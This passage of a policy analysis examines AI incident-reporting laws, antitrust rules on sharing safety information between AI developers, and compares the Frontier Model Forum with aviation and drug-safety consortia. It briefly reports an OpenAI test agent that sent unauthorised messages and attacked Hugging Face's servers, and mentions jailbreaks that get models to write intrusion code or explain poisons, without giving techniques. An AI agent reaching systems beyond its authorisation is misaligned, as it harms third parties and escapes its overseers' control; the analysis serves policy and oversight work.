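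| SAFE AI Act (draft) | Government evaluators work inside the companies | Binding safety standards, and limits on how fast capabilities may grow |

The revised FRONTIER Act is the least demanding of the three. Jay Obernolte, a Republican, partnered with its sponsor, Lori Trahan, on the original version but has not formally joined her on the new one. Tam says several bipartisan proposals in Congress would require incident reports. None of the three new bills would override stronger state laws, so developers would still have to comply with those of California and New York.

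Other countries are also moving towards compulsory reporting. On 10 November Australia's government announced that it would require developers of the most advanced models to notify it "rapidly" of incidents, with significant penalties for those that didn't. A government review of the OpenAI agent's intrusion had recommended considering compulsory reporting, with deadlines, of misaligned AI behaviour and cyber incidents involving agents. The government has accepted the recommendations but has not yet published draft legislation.

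Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, has called for incident reporting and suggested starting with a pilot programme in which interested countries would develop a secure way to share the information, The Independent Singapore reports. He was speaking at a meeting about a joint statement on controlling advanced AI. Leaders from 30 countries have signed the statement, but those of the United States and China have not, which would limit the information that participants in a pilot could share about developers based there.

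### Keeping sharing and reporting apart

Such laws give new weight to the Forum's warning that firms will share less if sharing can trigger a duty to report.

Suppose a developer notices that one of its test agents has reached a real server, apparently without doing damage, and wants to warn five rivals. If describing such an event in writing starts a legal reporting deadline, the developer's lawyers may tell it to wait or say nothing. A better law would make the duty to report depend on the event itself. The developer would have to report a serious break-in whether or not it had told its rivals, and a warning about a minor one would create no new duty.

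That would not remove every reason for silence, because the warning would still be a dated record of what the firm knew. Piper Alderman's *Australia's AI Inquiry* (2026) describes a partial remedy proposed by an Australian parliamentary committee. Under the proposal, when companies must report possible unauthorised activity to certain authorities, regulators could not use the reported information as a basis for penalties. Regulators could still investigate independently and punish a firm for what they found. The FAA gives similar protection to pilots who report to NASA. But the committee's proposal covers reports to authorities, and it's not clear that it would protect a warning from one developer to another.

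The opposite risk is that firms will use voluntary sharing to avoid reporting. Developers often have to judge for themselves whether an event was serious enough to report or only a near miss. If OpenAI had noticed its agents' unauthorised messages before any agent attacked Hugging Face, it could reasonably have called the event a near miss, because there would have been no victim and no damage. Other developers would have had good reason to want to know, but under a purely voluntary scheme OpenAI could have kept it to itself.

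Deadlines involve a similar compromise. The Forum says they should leave time for a thorough analysis, because early reports can be unreliable, whereas Australia wants reports quickly. A law could require a short notice first and a full explanation later. If the first notice were due 15 days after discovery, OpenAI would have had until 4 August, 24 days after the Hugging Face attack began, to report it. A deadline counted from discovery would not help with a break-in that a developer failed to notice for three months.

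## The legal basis for sharing between AI developers, 2014 to December 2026

Congress has passed no law specifically for sharing AI safety information, so a developer that wants to warn a rival has to work out for itself what antitrust law allows. Its lawyers rely on general competition law, a 2015 law on cyber threats that has lapsed twice, and statements by the agencies that enforce antitrust law. By contrast, when a developer has to report an incident to a government, the law usually sets out what the report must contain and who receives it.

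### What antitrust law forbids

The main US rule is section 1 of the Sherman Act, which prohibits agreements "in restraint of trade". As Felstead explains, courts condemn some agreements whatever the firms' reasons, including agreements to fix prices, divide up markets or limit output. They judge most others under the "rule of reason", weighing the benefits to competition against the harm.

Suppose two developers agree never to sell their safest models for less than $50 a month, so that both can afford more safety research. A court would treat this as price fixing and ignore the reason. If the same developers sent each other jailbreaks, a court would probably weigh the effects on competition, and Felstead expects courts to allow most exchanges of this kind. The developers could argue that sharing gives customers more reliable products, but a general claim that it makes the public safer might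 not be enough.

Section 1 applies only if firms have agreed on something, so a developer can decide on its own to delay its model. OpenAI's charter is a harder case. It commits the company to "stop competing with and start assisting" a safety-conscious project that comes close to building artificial general intelligence first. OpenAI could stop competing on its own, but the other project would have to accept its help, and Felstead thinks that acceptance might count as an agreement to limit output.

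Firms that exchange information can also compete less without a formal agreement, or even a discussion, because they know each other's plans. Suppose a developer plans to cut its monthly subscription price from $20 to $15 in January, when it expects a rival to launch a better model. The rival then sends a safety notice about that model, mentioning that extra tests have delayed the launch until April. The developer keeps its price at $20 for three more months, and its 10 million subscribers pay $150 million more than they would have.

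A notice that lists the internet addresses behind an attack has no such effect, because the recipient blocks the addresses and goes on competing as before. News of a capability falls somewhere in between. A developer that learns a rival's unreleased model can repair software unaided might hurry to match it, as in the earlier example of the $200 million training method, or might give up on a competing product. Either way, it would be basing a business decision on information it couldn't have had in an ordinary market.

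Mondaq makes a similar distinction. It treats vulnerabilities, malicious uses, incident reports and defensive techniques as safer to share, and model capabilities, release timing and training investment as closer to competitively sensitive information. Two of the 2025 agreement's three categories, vulnerabilities and threats, are therefore fairly safe to share, while capabilities of concern are riskier. A sender can reduce the risk by leaving out launch dates and prices, but must still reveal the capability itself.

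Using an intermediary doesn't by itself make an exchange lawful. Two US appeals courts recently considered software that recommends prices to competing businesses. Mayer Brown's *Antitrust At Scale* (2026) reports that both decisions depended on whether the software pooled competitors' non-public information. These cases have limited relevance to the Forum because it handles safety information rather than prices, but they are a good reason for it to keep commercial details out of its files.

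### What the agencies have said

In April 2014 the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the two federal agencies that enforce antitrust law, said in a joint policy statement that properly designed sharing of cyber threat information was unlikely to raise antitrust concerns. The statement covered technical material such as threat signatures and defensive measures, not prices, customers, costs or strategic plans.

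The statement is probably the firms' best official support for exchanging attack data, but it doesn't settle whether they may discuss capabilities or release dates. It also describes only how the agencies intend to use their own powers. State attorneys general and private companies can bring antitrust cases too, and a court may find the statement persuasive but doesn't have to follow it.

The agencies' broader guidelines on collaboration between competitors dated from 2000. In December 2024, in the last weeks of the Biden administration, the agencies withdrew them without a replacement. According to Mondaq's *The FTC And DOJ Seek Public Comment On Antitrust Guidance*, the agencies said the guidelines no longer reflected court decisions and relied on outdated methods of analysis. Andrew Ferguson, then an FTC commissioner and now its chairman, dissented. He later said the withdrawal had "left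 millions of businesses in the dark", as quoted in *The “Safety” Cartel*, from the newsletter aicentral.

The Forum probably lost less from the withdrawal than this suggests. The guidelines had included "safety zones", in which the agencies presumed that a collaboration was lawful. One covered firms with a combined market share of 20% or less, a limit that a group including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic would be very unlikely to meet. Another covered joint research if at least three independent research efforts could serve as close substitutes. It was arguable whether enough outside developers were that close to the Forum's members, but Felstead doubts that either zone would have helped.

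In February 2026 the agencies began work on new guidance. Winston & Strawn's *FTC And DOJ Request Public Comments* (2026) lists data sharing among the topics for comment. The agencies were still revising the guidelines in July, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026). In September Stanley Woodward, who heads the Justice Department's antitrust division, said the administration was considering whether to update the cybersecurity guidance for AI.

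A developer can describe a proposed exchange to the Justice Department and ask for a "business review" without waiting for new guidance. The department will reply that it doesn't intend to sue, that it will sue, or that it declines to say. Felstead suggests that the possibility of the last answer may discourage firms from asking, since it would leave them as uncertain as before and draw the department's attention to them. Even a favourable reply states only the department's present intention, and the department can still sue later.

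### The 2015 cyber-sharing law

The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 offers firmer protection because it binds courts as well as agencies. Its antitrust exemption allows private firms to exchange a "cyber threat indicator" or a defensive measure for cybersecurity purposes, and to help one another prevent, investigate or limit a threat. The Congressional Research Service's *The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015* (2026) lists the law's other main protections: firms are not liable for sharing that follows its rules, and the shared information is exempt from federal and state disclosure requirements. Firms must remove personal information before sharing.

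The law doesn't mention AI, so its protection depends on how well AI safety information fits terms Congress chose for ordinary computer security. In the government's sharing programme under the law, an indicator is a technical trace or observation that suggests an attack "is imminent or is currently underway", or that someone may already have broken in. A court would look to the statute rather than the programme's definition, and the statute limits the antitrust exemption to information that helps with a cybersecurity threat to an information system or the data in it.

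| Information a developer might share | Covered? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Stolen account credentials | Yes | They point to a break-in that has happened or may soon happen |
| A jailbreak | Arguable | It is a technique for defeating a safeguard, but the computer system itself may be unharmed |
| A finding that a model helps with weapons | No | The threat is to people, not to an information system |

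The legal question is easy when the information concerns stolen credentials. If a developer finds 200 of its customers' passwords for sale, it can tell its rivals how the thief got them and which addresses the thief used, once it has removed the customers' names.

Whether a jailbreak is covered probably depends on what it does. The Congressional Research Service includes the identification of a new technique among its examples of indicators, which helps the argument for coverage. A jailbreak that makes an AI agent hand over files from a company's network directly threatens an information system. One that makes a chatbot explain how to prepare a poison may not, since the user may have a valid account and the developer's computers still work normally. A cautious lawyer might approve sharing the first but hesitate over the second, although the second could do more harm.

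The law does not cover the weapons finding, even if it is the most urgent warning of the three, because nobody has attacked anything and the danger comes from information the model can provide. A finding that a model has become good at hacking is slightly closer to being covered, because the eventual targets would be computer systems. But it describes a possible future attack, and there may be no attacker yet.

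The legal basis for sharing information about distillation is also uncertain. Using fraudulent accounts looks like unauthorised access, but the accounts Anthropic described extracted ordinary answers from a working model. This uncertainty may partly explain why, as Bloomberg reported in April, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google limited what they told one another. Ten days after that report, a journalist asked Omeed Assefi, then acting head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, about the firms' information sharing. He declined to discuss it specifically but said it was "certainly something that we monitor in the AI space", according to Semafor's *DOJ antitrust chief wants US to be AI giant* (2026).

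### Two lapses and a third deadline

Congress gave the law a ten-year term, which ended on 30 September 2025, six months after the Forum announced its agreement. Since then, Congress has renewed it for only a few months at a time.

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| 30 September 2025 | The original term ends, and the law lapses during a government shutdown |
| Late 2025 | Congress revives the law until 30 January 2026 |
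| 3 February 2026 | After a second lapse of a few days, President Trump signs an extension to 30 September |
| 8 August 2026 | The Senate votes 90–6 for a temporary spending bill that extends the law to 11 December |
| September 2026 | The House approves the bill by 370–48 and sends it to the president |

The bill became law. DiMolfetta's *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization* (2026) reported on 2 November that it kept the protections in place until 11 December. Banks, utilities and other industries wanted Congress to use the annual defence bill to extend them to 2035. Three weeks later, Bureaucracy Times' *Congress Has Let the Government's Cyber Info-Sharing Law Lapse Twice* (2026) still gave 11 December as the expiry date.

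Most lawmakers seem to support the law. The main obstacle to a long renewal has been Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the committee responsible and wants to address free-speech concerns at the same time, according to Federal News Network's *CR extends cyber info sharing law through December* (2026). Industry associations have warned that another lapse would endanger Gold Eagle, a new Treasury Department clearinghouse where companies and agencies use AI to help find and repair software flaws.

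Computer Weekly's *US punts renewal of threat data sharing law to September* says the law's lapse in October 2025 had a limited effect on actual sharing. This is weak evidence that firms could manage without the law, because they had good reason to expect Congress to restore it soon. Wiley Rein's *Congress Reauthorizes CISA 2015 Through September* (2026) notes that the February renewal applied retroactively from the original expiry. A firm that shared an indicator during the gap therefore regained its protection, but its lawyers couldn't have been sure of that when they approved the message.

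If the law expires for good, developers may worry less about antitrust than about losing the protections from lawsuits and public disclosure, which would be harder to replace. The 2014 statement would still apply, and a court would probably find an exchange of stolen passwords reasonable without any antitrust exemption. The Congressional Research Service warns that without the other protections, companies may be less willing to share with the government and with one another.

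A long renewal might not help AI developers much either. The February extension changed only the law's expiry date and left its definitions as they were, according to Hunton's *Congress Extends Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 through September 2026*. If Congress extended the law to 2035 in the same way, the status of jailbreaks could stay unclear for another nine years. The Congressional Research Service mentions wider definitions as one change Congress could make when it renews the law.

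### The cooperative research statute

The National Cooperative Research and Production Act, which Congress first passed in 1984 and expanded in 1993, doesn't have an expiry problem, but it protects firms less. It covers joint ventures, including those that test models or exchange research information, as well as organisations that develop standards. Its main benefits are:

- A court must judge the venture under the rule of reason and can't condemn it outright.
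- If the venture has notified the agencies, a plaintiff who wins can recover only the actual loss. Antitrust plaintiffs can normally recover three times as much.
- A venture that wins the case may be able to recover its legal fees from the plaintiff.

For example, if an exchange of safety information caused a smaller competitor to lose $40 million, the firms might have to pay $120 million without a notification and $40 million with one. This is a useful limit, though the firms would still have to defend the case.

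The statute's definition of a joint venture excludes exchanges of information about costs, sales, prices, marketing or distribution unless the venture reasonably needs that information. It also excludes agreements that restrict how members market or distribute their products. Felstead concludes that designing jailbreak tests together or sharing technical benchmarks would probably qualify, but that agreeing to pause development might not. A notice containing a launch date might not qualify either, unless the firms could explain why the date was necessary.

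Another reason warnings about attacks fit the statute awkwardly is that passing on a list of stolen passwords is hardly research. The 2015 law covers such sharing, so the two statutes together protect more than either does alone. The main gap is a bare warning about a dangerous capability, which is not about a cyber threat and may not be part of any joint research project. The firms could narrow the gap by testing their models for weapons-related capabilities as a joint project, which would make the results research information.

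It is unclear whether the Forum has notified the agencies, or whether PSTC, the drug companies' consortium, ever did. The Forum seems a plausible candidate, since its members have a written agreement and the statute's rule-of-reason protection applies to firms carrying out a contract. Notifying the agencies would involve public notice of the venture, which may not appeal to firms that have kept their agreement secret. But they could presumably disclose that they exchange safety research without disclosing any jailbreaks.

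### Export controls, public records and Europe

Other laws may restrict sharing that antitrust law permits. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* lists export controls, trade secrets and private lawsuits among the other legal risks of cooperation between AI developers. Export controls restrict the transfer of some technical information to foreigners. A developer that had tested whether its model could help make a nerve agent might need to check the nationality of everyone on a rival's safety team before sending the details. It could send a short summary instead, but the rival might then be unable to repeat the test.

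Public-records law applies only to information that reaches the government, so a message from Anthropic to Google is not a public record, but the same message to a federal agency might be. The 2015 law exempts cyber threat information from disclosure, which should cover the stolen passwords. A weapons finding would be protected only if it fit one of the general exemptions in freedom-of-information law, such as the one for confidential business information. Airlines have stronger protection because Congress has restricted the release of specific kinds of aviation safety records.

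European competition law applies to US developers that do business in Europe, and a US exemption wouldn't protect them there. According to Mayer Brown, EU regulators don't need to prove a formal agreement, since an exchange of information can be enough to establish a violation. Britain's competition authority has been investigating several hotel chains since February 2026 over information they may have shared through a common data provider. The EU exempts some research agreements between competitors, and this exemption might cover joint safety tests. Felstead leaves it to later research to determine whether the exemption would suit AI developers.

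### Proposals for an exemption

Felstead wants Congress to go further than the existing laws, because even a firm that expects to win may wish to avoid the cost of an investigation. He suggests copying the antitrust exemption in the 2015 law and applying it to AI risks. He also suggests changing the cooperative research statute so that developers could agree to pause work in response to a specific danger, provided the process was transparent, time-limited and open to review.

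The Law Reform Institute has drafted a bill of the first kind, the Collaboration on Frontier Model Risks Act. The May 2025 draft would let firms exchange "information or assistance relating to a frontier model risk" to prevent, investigate or reduce that risk. It would close the main gap in current law, because it would clearly cover a warning that a model helps with weapons.

The draft's wording may be too broad. A launch date could "relate to" a risk if the risk begins when the model comes out, and two firms that delayed their models together might call this "assistance". The purpose requirement would catch some abuses, but firms can usually find a safety reason for a delay that also suits them commercially. The institute would let the agencies ask a court to stop anticompetitive conduct that the exemption would otherwise allow. A court order could end the conduct, but customers who had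 already overpaid might not get their money back. Excluding prices, launch dates and joint delays from the exemption would remove much of this danger without affecting ordinary safety warnings.

The proposal became politically important on 12 September 2026, when Anthropic's Dario Amodei called for the industry to slow down. He wrote that the US government would "need to issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations", according to The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*. By early October, AI companies had gone further and asked Congress and federal regulators for a "broad exemption" that would let them slow development together, according to Koenig (2026), *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*.

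A waiver for conversations carries very different risks from a waiver for a slowdown. Developers can already discuss jailbreaks and attacks with fairly little legal risk, as long as they leave out commercial details. An agreement to slow down limits output, and courts usually condemn such agreements outright. Felstead shows how much the form of a slowdown matters by examining four versions of a plan from the researchers Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett. Under their plan, developers would pause work when a model failed a test for dangerous capabilities.

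| How developers come to pause | Antitrust risk |
|---|---|
| Each decides for itself | Low, because there is no agreement |
| They sign a contract to pause together | High, because a court could condemn it outright |
| Each hires the same outside auditor and pauses if any firm's model fails | Uncertain; the auditor's independence may persuade a court to weigh the effects |
| A law requires them to pause | None |

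The administration also probably could not give Amodei what he asked for, because an agency can promise not to sue but only a statute can prevent private lawsuits. One existing law that might help is Section 708 of the Defense Production Act, which allows the president to arrange voluntary agreements with industry for national defence and may give the companies a defence in antitrust cases. The president would have to be willing to use it, and the companies would have to show that their agreement served national defence.

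### Is an exemption necessary?

OpenAI disagreed with Anthropic about the need for permission. Its head of global policy, Chris Lehane, said that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had been working together on safety for several weeks and that he saw no need for a waiver to discuss it. He cited airlines as a precedent, according to Perfil's *EE.UU. evalúa actualizar reglas antimonopolio ante los nuevos riesgos de la IA*.

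Lehane is probably right about most safety conversations, but the airline comparison supports his view less than he suggests. Airlines have exchanged safety data for years without obvious harm to competition. However, their special protections limit what the FAA can do with the data and who can see it, and don't exempt them from antitrust law. The government also helps run their data pool, whereas the three AI firms were apparently talking among themselves. Bloomberg also reported that antitrust worries had limited OpenAI's own exchange with the other two firms on distillation, which is hard to reconcile with Lehane's view.

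Several current and former officials agree with OpenAI that existing law is sufficient. Woodward promised a meeting to any leading AI developer with a concern, and said on 17 September that none had asked for one. Jonathan Kanter, who led the antitrust division under President Biden, said that legitimate cooperation on safety needs no exemption because antitrust law doesn't prohibit it. Miller, who is in private practice, similarly argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that developers have more room to work together than the debate suggests.

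These assurances carry some weight because the people giving them have led or advised on enforcement, but they can't bind anyone else who might sue. The Legal 500's *Antitrust & Competition Technology Q3 2026 Update* (2026) mentions a new private lawsuit accusing leading AI developers of coordinating to slow technological progress. That lawsuit concerns an alleged slowdown, so it doesn't show that a firm would be sued for sharing a jailbreak with its rivals.

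No developer had asked Woodward for a meeting, which would be odd if antitrust law were blocking ordinary warnings. The firms may have feared a noncommittal answer, as Felstead suggests. They may also have had little to ask about, because their lawyers had already approved the exchanges they most wanted. The second explanation fits the Forum's report that members were sharing jailbreaks by February 2026.

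### The "moat-digging" objection

Ferguson, the FTC chairman, was more hostile. On 15 September, he said that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of AI companies that seek new regulations and an antitrust exemption at the same time (Godoy, 2026, *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*). He stressed that this was his personal opinion. He thought the companies wanted barriers against challengers, and called the combination "moat-digging".

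The suspicion is reasonable when it is about a slowdown. Suppose three leading developers agree not to train larger models for a year, and a new law requires every competitor to pass a costly safety test. The leaders save on training and keep their customers, while smaller firms struggle to catch up. The effect on competitors and customers is the same even if all three leaders sincerely worry about safety.

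Ferguson's argument is much weaker against an exemption for technical warnings. A newcomer loses nothing when Google tells OpenAI about a jailbreak, unless the leading firms use the exchange to fix weaknesses they hide from everyone else. Lawmakers could deal with that by requiring any protected exchange to admit smaller developers on fair terms.

Ferguson's own description of the market also complicates the argument. In August he called competition among model developers "pretty ferocious" and said that the cost of building a competitive model seemed to be falling (Broadband Breakfast, *Federal Trade Commission Chairman Sees AI Antitrust Risks Upstream*, 2026). If he is right, the leaders would find it harder to keep newcomers out, but customers would lose a lot if such fierce competitors agreed to slow down.

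Hanley and Rao (2026) share his suspicion. In *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, they call the request for an exemption a "ruse" but propose a way to structure safety talks until Washington provides better leadership. These positions are consistent if their objection is mainly to firms setting the limits of their own immunity.

The case for updated guidance is stronger than the case for a broad exemption. The agencies could confirm that the 2014 statement covers jailbreaks and explain how to warn rivals about a dangerous capability without revealing release plans. This would take little effort and wouldn't protect a cartel. Developers would still face some risk of private lawsuits over capability warnings, but a narrow law could remove it.

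If developers believe they must pause together, the safest legal route is for Congress to require it, because firms that comply with a law aren't making a private agreement to limit output. The draft SAFE AI Act would take this route by limiting how fast capabilities may grow. Elected lawmakers, rather than the companies that stood to gain from the pause, would then decide how long it lasted and which firms it covered.

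## The Forum beside its precedents: scope, verification, membership and results

The table compares the Forum with ASIAS, which pools flight data, and PSTC, which tests safety biomarkers for drugs. "Not public" means the Forum hasn't said whether something happens, so it may be happening.

| | The Forum | ASIAS | PSTC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | Vulnerabilities, threats and capabilities of concern in frontier AI | Recorded flight data, employees' reports, radar and weather records | Tests that detect organ damage from drugs |
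| Legal basis | A private agreement and general law; the 2015 cyber-sharing law protects some items | Agreements with MITRE, backed by statutes and FAA rules on disclosure and enforcement | A private agreement and general law |
| Who analyses the data | Each firm that receives an item; the Forum's own part is mostly not public | MITRE, once the joint board approves a study | Members' scientists and C-Path, then the regulators |
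| Who verifies | Recipients can try what they receive; any check for missing items is not public | MITRE can compare airlines' data with radar; the inspector general audits the programme | Other members, to a limited extent; then the regulators, who see results for individual animals |
| Who may join | Frontier developers that meet the Forum's criteria | Airlines and other aircraft operators; unions, trade associations and universities can take part | Drug and biotechnology companies, with academic partners |
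| Regulator's role | None under the agreement | The FAA funds the programme and co-chairs its board | The FDA and EMA advise, then decide |
| What becomes public | The categories, the permitted uses and general statements about results | Membership, amounts of data and the resulting safety measures | The regulators' decisions, reasons and main figures |

The three schemes also differ in who pays the intermediary. The FAA funds ASIAS, according to the business aviation trade association NBAA (2017), so MITRE doesn't depend on the airlines for its fee. C-Path started with money from public bodies and foundations. The Forum's income comes from the six firms whose submissions it would have to check.

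### A jailbreak, a landing and a kidney marker

If a tester at a member company finds a jailbreak that gets its newest model to write code for breaking into a bank, and colleagues confirm that it works, someone has to decide whether to tell the other five members of the Forum. Who decides, and how soon, is not public. If the company shares the jailbreak, the other members' safety teams can try it on their own models that afternoon, which is a good check that it is real. But they can't tell whether the company has found other jailbreaks and withheld them.

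Five models might be repaired as a result, but outsiders would see none of the repairs. They would read only a general statement like the one in the Frontier Model Forum's February 2026 update, that "jailbreak repositories" and other shared material had supported members' safety work. They would have read the same statement if the company had said nothing.

An aircraft records its landing whether or not anyone wants to report it. If the approach is unstable, meaning the aircraft is still too fast, too high or badly lined up near the runway, the airline's software flags it. The record stays on the airline's own equipment, at what Melby (2009), in slides for MITRE, calls "airline nodes" on a private network. According to the Flight Safety Foundation, each airline signs an agreement that lets analysts read its de-identified records over that network, and it is among the first to receive their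 reports. The Foundation also explains that the members must agree before analysts can search the records to find out whether unstable approaches are increasing at one airport.

The public sees only the results of this process. In 2020, for example, ASIAS studied unstable approaches by small private planes and other non-airline aircraft. The FAA's safety team then held a briefing to remind crews to watch their speed and height on approach. Pilots could attend without learning whose flights had prompted it.

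Merck and Novartis shared their results on the kidney marker KIM-1 in a third way. They chose to put the marker forward, and the other PSTC members saw their results. The regulators then asked for readings from individual rats and did their own analysis, so after the first choice the companies had much less control over what others could see. The regulators' decision on what the marker could be used for was public, so even a children's doctor with no connection to PSTC can look it up. *Aminoglycoside-induced nephrotoxicity in children* reports that Japan's regulator also accepted the seven markers, and that only KIM-1 is specific to the first stretch of the tubule, which gentamicin and similar antibiotics injure.

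An airline decides once, when it joins, to supply data from every flight, whereas a developer decides whether to share each jailbreak it finds. If a developer confirms 40 jailbreaks and shares only 6, its rivals can't distinguish it from a developer that found 6 and shared them all. An airline with 300 unstable approaches in 10,000 landings contributes both numbers, so MITRE can calculate a rate of 3% and compare it with other airlines' rates.

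Aviation uses both methods, and their results differed widely at Reagan National. Pilots filed 85 reports of close calls there, too few to suggest that radar had recorded more than 15,000 encounters, most of them probably harmless.

Developers could also contribute routinely, for example by each running the same 500 attack prompts against its current models every week and submitting all the results. This would be harder than pooling flight data such as airspeed, which every aircraft measures in much the same way. Developers have no common measure of how badly a safeguard has failed, and their ordinary logs contain customers' private conversations.

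The rating scale for cyber jailbreaks could become such a measure. The Frontier Model Forum's *Introducing the FMF Jailbreak Rating Framework for Frontier Cyber Threats* (2026) promises further tests of whether different assessors rate the same jailbreak similarly. If they don't, pooled scores would mostly reflect who did the scoring.

### The three schemes at the same age

The Forum turned three in July 2026. The nearest figures for ASIAS and PSTC come from when each was a little under three.

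| | The Forum | ASIAS | PSTC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date of comparison | July 2026 | June 2010 | January 2009 |
| Age | 36 months | 32 months | 34 months |
| Members at the start | 4 developers | 7 airlines | 8 drug companies |
| Members at this age | 6 developers | 30 airlines | The 16 largest drug companies |
| Share of the industry | Not public | About 75% of US flights | Unknown, but all of the largest companies |
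| Amount shared | Not public | Data from 7.2 million flights | Rat studies from three laboratories |
| Results that outsiders can check | 17 issue briefs and 5 technical reports; repairs due to sharing are not public | 3 measures against crashes into terrain, and the first benchmarks for airlines | 7 kidney markers that two regulators accepted |

Some of these figures are approximate. ASIAS says that seven airlines signed up at the start, while MITRE says that four initially agreed to share data. The 75% figure comes from AeroSafety World (2009) and refers to flights in 2008. C-Path's figure of 16 companies dates from about the time of the kidney results. *Food and drug administration's critical path initiative and innovations in drug development* places those results in May 2008, when PSTC was 26 months old.

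The comparison is somewhat unfair to the Forum because its members had no sharing agreement for its first 20 months. The exchange had been running for only 16 months by July 2026, and it reached 20 months in late November. At 20 months, PSTC had sent regulators nine batches of data. At 22 months, ASIAS held records of more than 5 million flights and 50,000 reports from employees. The Forum's equivalent figures are still not public. Its late start may explain why it has few results to announce, but it can't explain why there is no count of what members have sent.

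Both older schemes also had a head start. Airlines had been collecting flight data for years before they pooled it, and Merck and Novartis had tested their kidney markers before showing them to the other members. ASIAS still took years to develop some of what people now admire in it. It took seven years, until 2014, to lead to safety measures that weren't prompted by an accident, and its members agreed only in 2015 to combine their different records of each flight. Anyone who had judged ASIAS after three years by its aim of predicting accidents would have called it a failure.

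Outsiders could see how many ASIAS airlines had yet to contribute flight data. AeroSafety World's *Safety News* (2010) reported that the 7.2 million flights came from 12 of the 30 airlines, though the other 18 may have supplied employees' reports. The Forum has six members, but it is not public how many have sent anything.

Counting members can also understate how much of an industry a consortium covers. The FAA (2022) found that 33 US carriers used FOQA and 62 used ASAP, and its percentages imply a total of 94 carriers. MITRE lists 46 airlines as members of ASIAS, perhaps half of all carriers, but those airlines operate more than 99% of US airline flights.

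No similar figure exists for AI. Six developers might account for nearly all use of advanced models, or much less, depending on whether one counts paying customers, questions answered or copies of freely available models. The Forum could at least choose a measure and publish an estimate.

### Completeness and joint analysis

No outsider is known to check whether the Forum's members share everything they should. The older aviation and drug schemes never fully managed to check this either. Airlines set their own limits for what counts as a fast approach, and about half of the airliners using Reagan National didn't save their traffic warnings. The drug regulators examined the rat studies closely but couldn't have noticed if a company had left one out.

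MITRE has radar data that don't come from the airlines, so it can detect some events that an airline fails to record. The nearest equivalent for AI is testing by rival companies, which can expose unreported jailbreaks in public models but not a stolen password or a dangerous ability in an unreleased model. The Forum's inability to check whether members report everything is therefore a small problem for jailbreaks but a serious one for threats and capabilities of concern.

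Confidentiality also leaves outsiders with little to assess. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) has an indicator for sharing information with other companies, which requires a firm to have shared more than it has disclosed publicly. That requirement is sensible, but outsiders can hardly tell who has met it when the exchange is confidential.

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) takes the easier approach of scoring what companies have written. It gives Amazon 75% for sharing information with industry and government, partly because Amazon's safety framework promises to share "threat patterns and indicators" through bodies such as the Forum. Amazon may well do so, but the score doesn't depend on how much it shares.

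The second possible shortfall is that the Forum has no neutral analyst comparable to MITRE. Such an analyst matters less for jailbreaks than for landings, because a rival can start repairs after seeing one working jailbreak, while in the earlier example it took 200 landings to show that an airport had a problem with fast approaches.

The Forum already produces some joint work, including its datasets of dual-use prompts and the rating scale. Experts from the member firms developed the scale, and officials from every member except Meta praised it in the announcement. Felstead thinks direct relationships between developers suit deeper technical work better than a convening body does, since two firms can commit staff and resources to each other.

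Some dangers are visible only when someone combines what several firms know. Suppose a man who wants to make a toxin divides the work into six steps and asks a different developer about each one. No firm would send a warning, because each would see only a question that gave it no reason to worry, such as one about growing bacteria or about filters. An analyst who could compare suspicious accounts across all six firms might recognise the sequence.

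Such an analyst would be expensive and would raise hard questions about customers' privacy. The Forum had operating revenue of only $3 million in its 2025 fiscal year, and it reports that 61% of its spending went on programmes of every kind. Results can also be slow. In 2022, ASIAS analysts helped bring about a new approach to one runway in Denver, angled three degrees away from the traffic landing on the parallel runway, which ended a decade of work on the risk of collisions there. A neutral analyst would help the Forum track attackers, but the Forum does not need one to exchange jailbreaks.

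### Regulators and missing developers

Regulators did a lot to make the older schemes effective. In 2010 the same two people, one from the FAA and one from industry, chaired both the ASIAS board and CAST, the body that chose the remedies. The people who heard about a hazard could therefore also act on it. PSTC existed largely to persuade regulators and would have had little purpose without them.

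There are good reasons for keeping officials out of the AI exchange. Engineers will probably speak more frankly if no agency is listening, and even the FAA doesn't see airlines' confidential records. A regulator's presence also doesn't guarantee action, since the FAA had the radar data from Reagan National and failed to use them. Meserole points out that many developers already have voluntary channels to the US government.

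These arguments justify withholding raw jailbreaks from officials, but they are less convincing about summaries. Suppose three members each discover, within a month, that an unreleased model of theirs can help someone make a nerve agent. Each might tell the government about its own model, but only the members would know about all three discoveries, which together suggest that the next developer's model will be able to do it too. An official who knew this could prepare for it without the prompts or even the firms' names.

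An exchange limited to companies also can't provide the classified threat intelligence that Gekker and colleagues want the government to share with AI developers. The lack of a regulator is therefore a smaller fault than it first appears, as long as someone with authority hears what the members have jointly learned, though whether anyone does is not public.

The Forum's small membership is easier to defend as a starting point than as a permanent arrangement. Six firms can build trust faster than sixty and are less likely to leak a dangerous jailbreak. The older schemes also began small, but ASIAS more than quadrupled its membership within three years of its launch, while the Forum has added two members since 2023 and none since May 2024.

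The Frontier Model Forum's own rules would allow more members, because it already counts some models behind the state of the art as frontier models. Elon Musk's xAI, which Banerjee and Aarne want in a government-led centre, is an obvious candidate. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* reports that xAI signed the White House accord of 29 September 2026, along with Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI and the chip maker Nvidia. The signatories agreed to meet regularly on safety standards. So xAI will discuss standards with four of the Forum's members but has no known right to receive the jailbreaks they share. Amazon and Microsoft belong to the Forum but didn't sign the accord.

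The Forum may not be to blame for this. Whether xAI has ever applied is not public, and a developer that won't publish safety guidelines or won't let safety reviews delay a model wouldn't qualify. But such a developer's customers need protection at least as much as other developers' customers do. Aviation's ASIAS offers a partial answer by letting dozens of unions, trade associations and universities take part if they accept its principles, although they operate no airline and have no flight data to give. The Forum could similarly send outside developers a short list of urgent flaws, require them to keep it secret, and reserve the full exchange for members.

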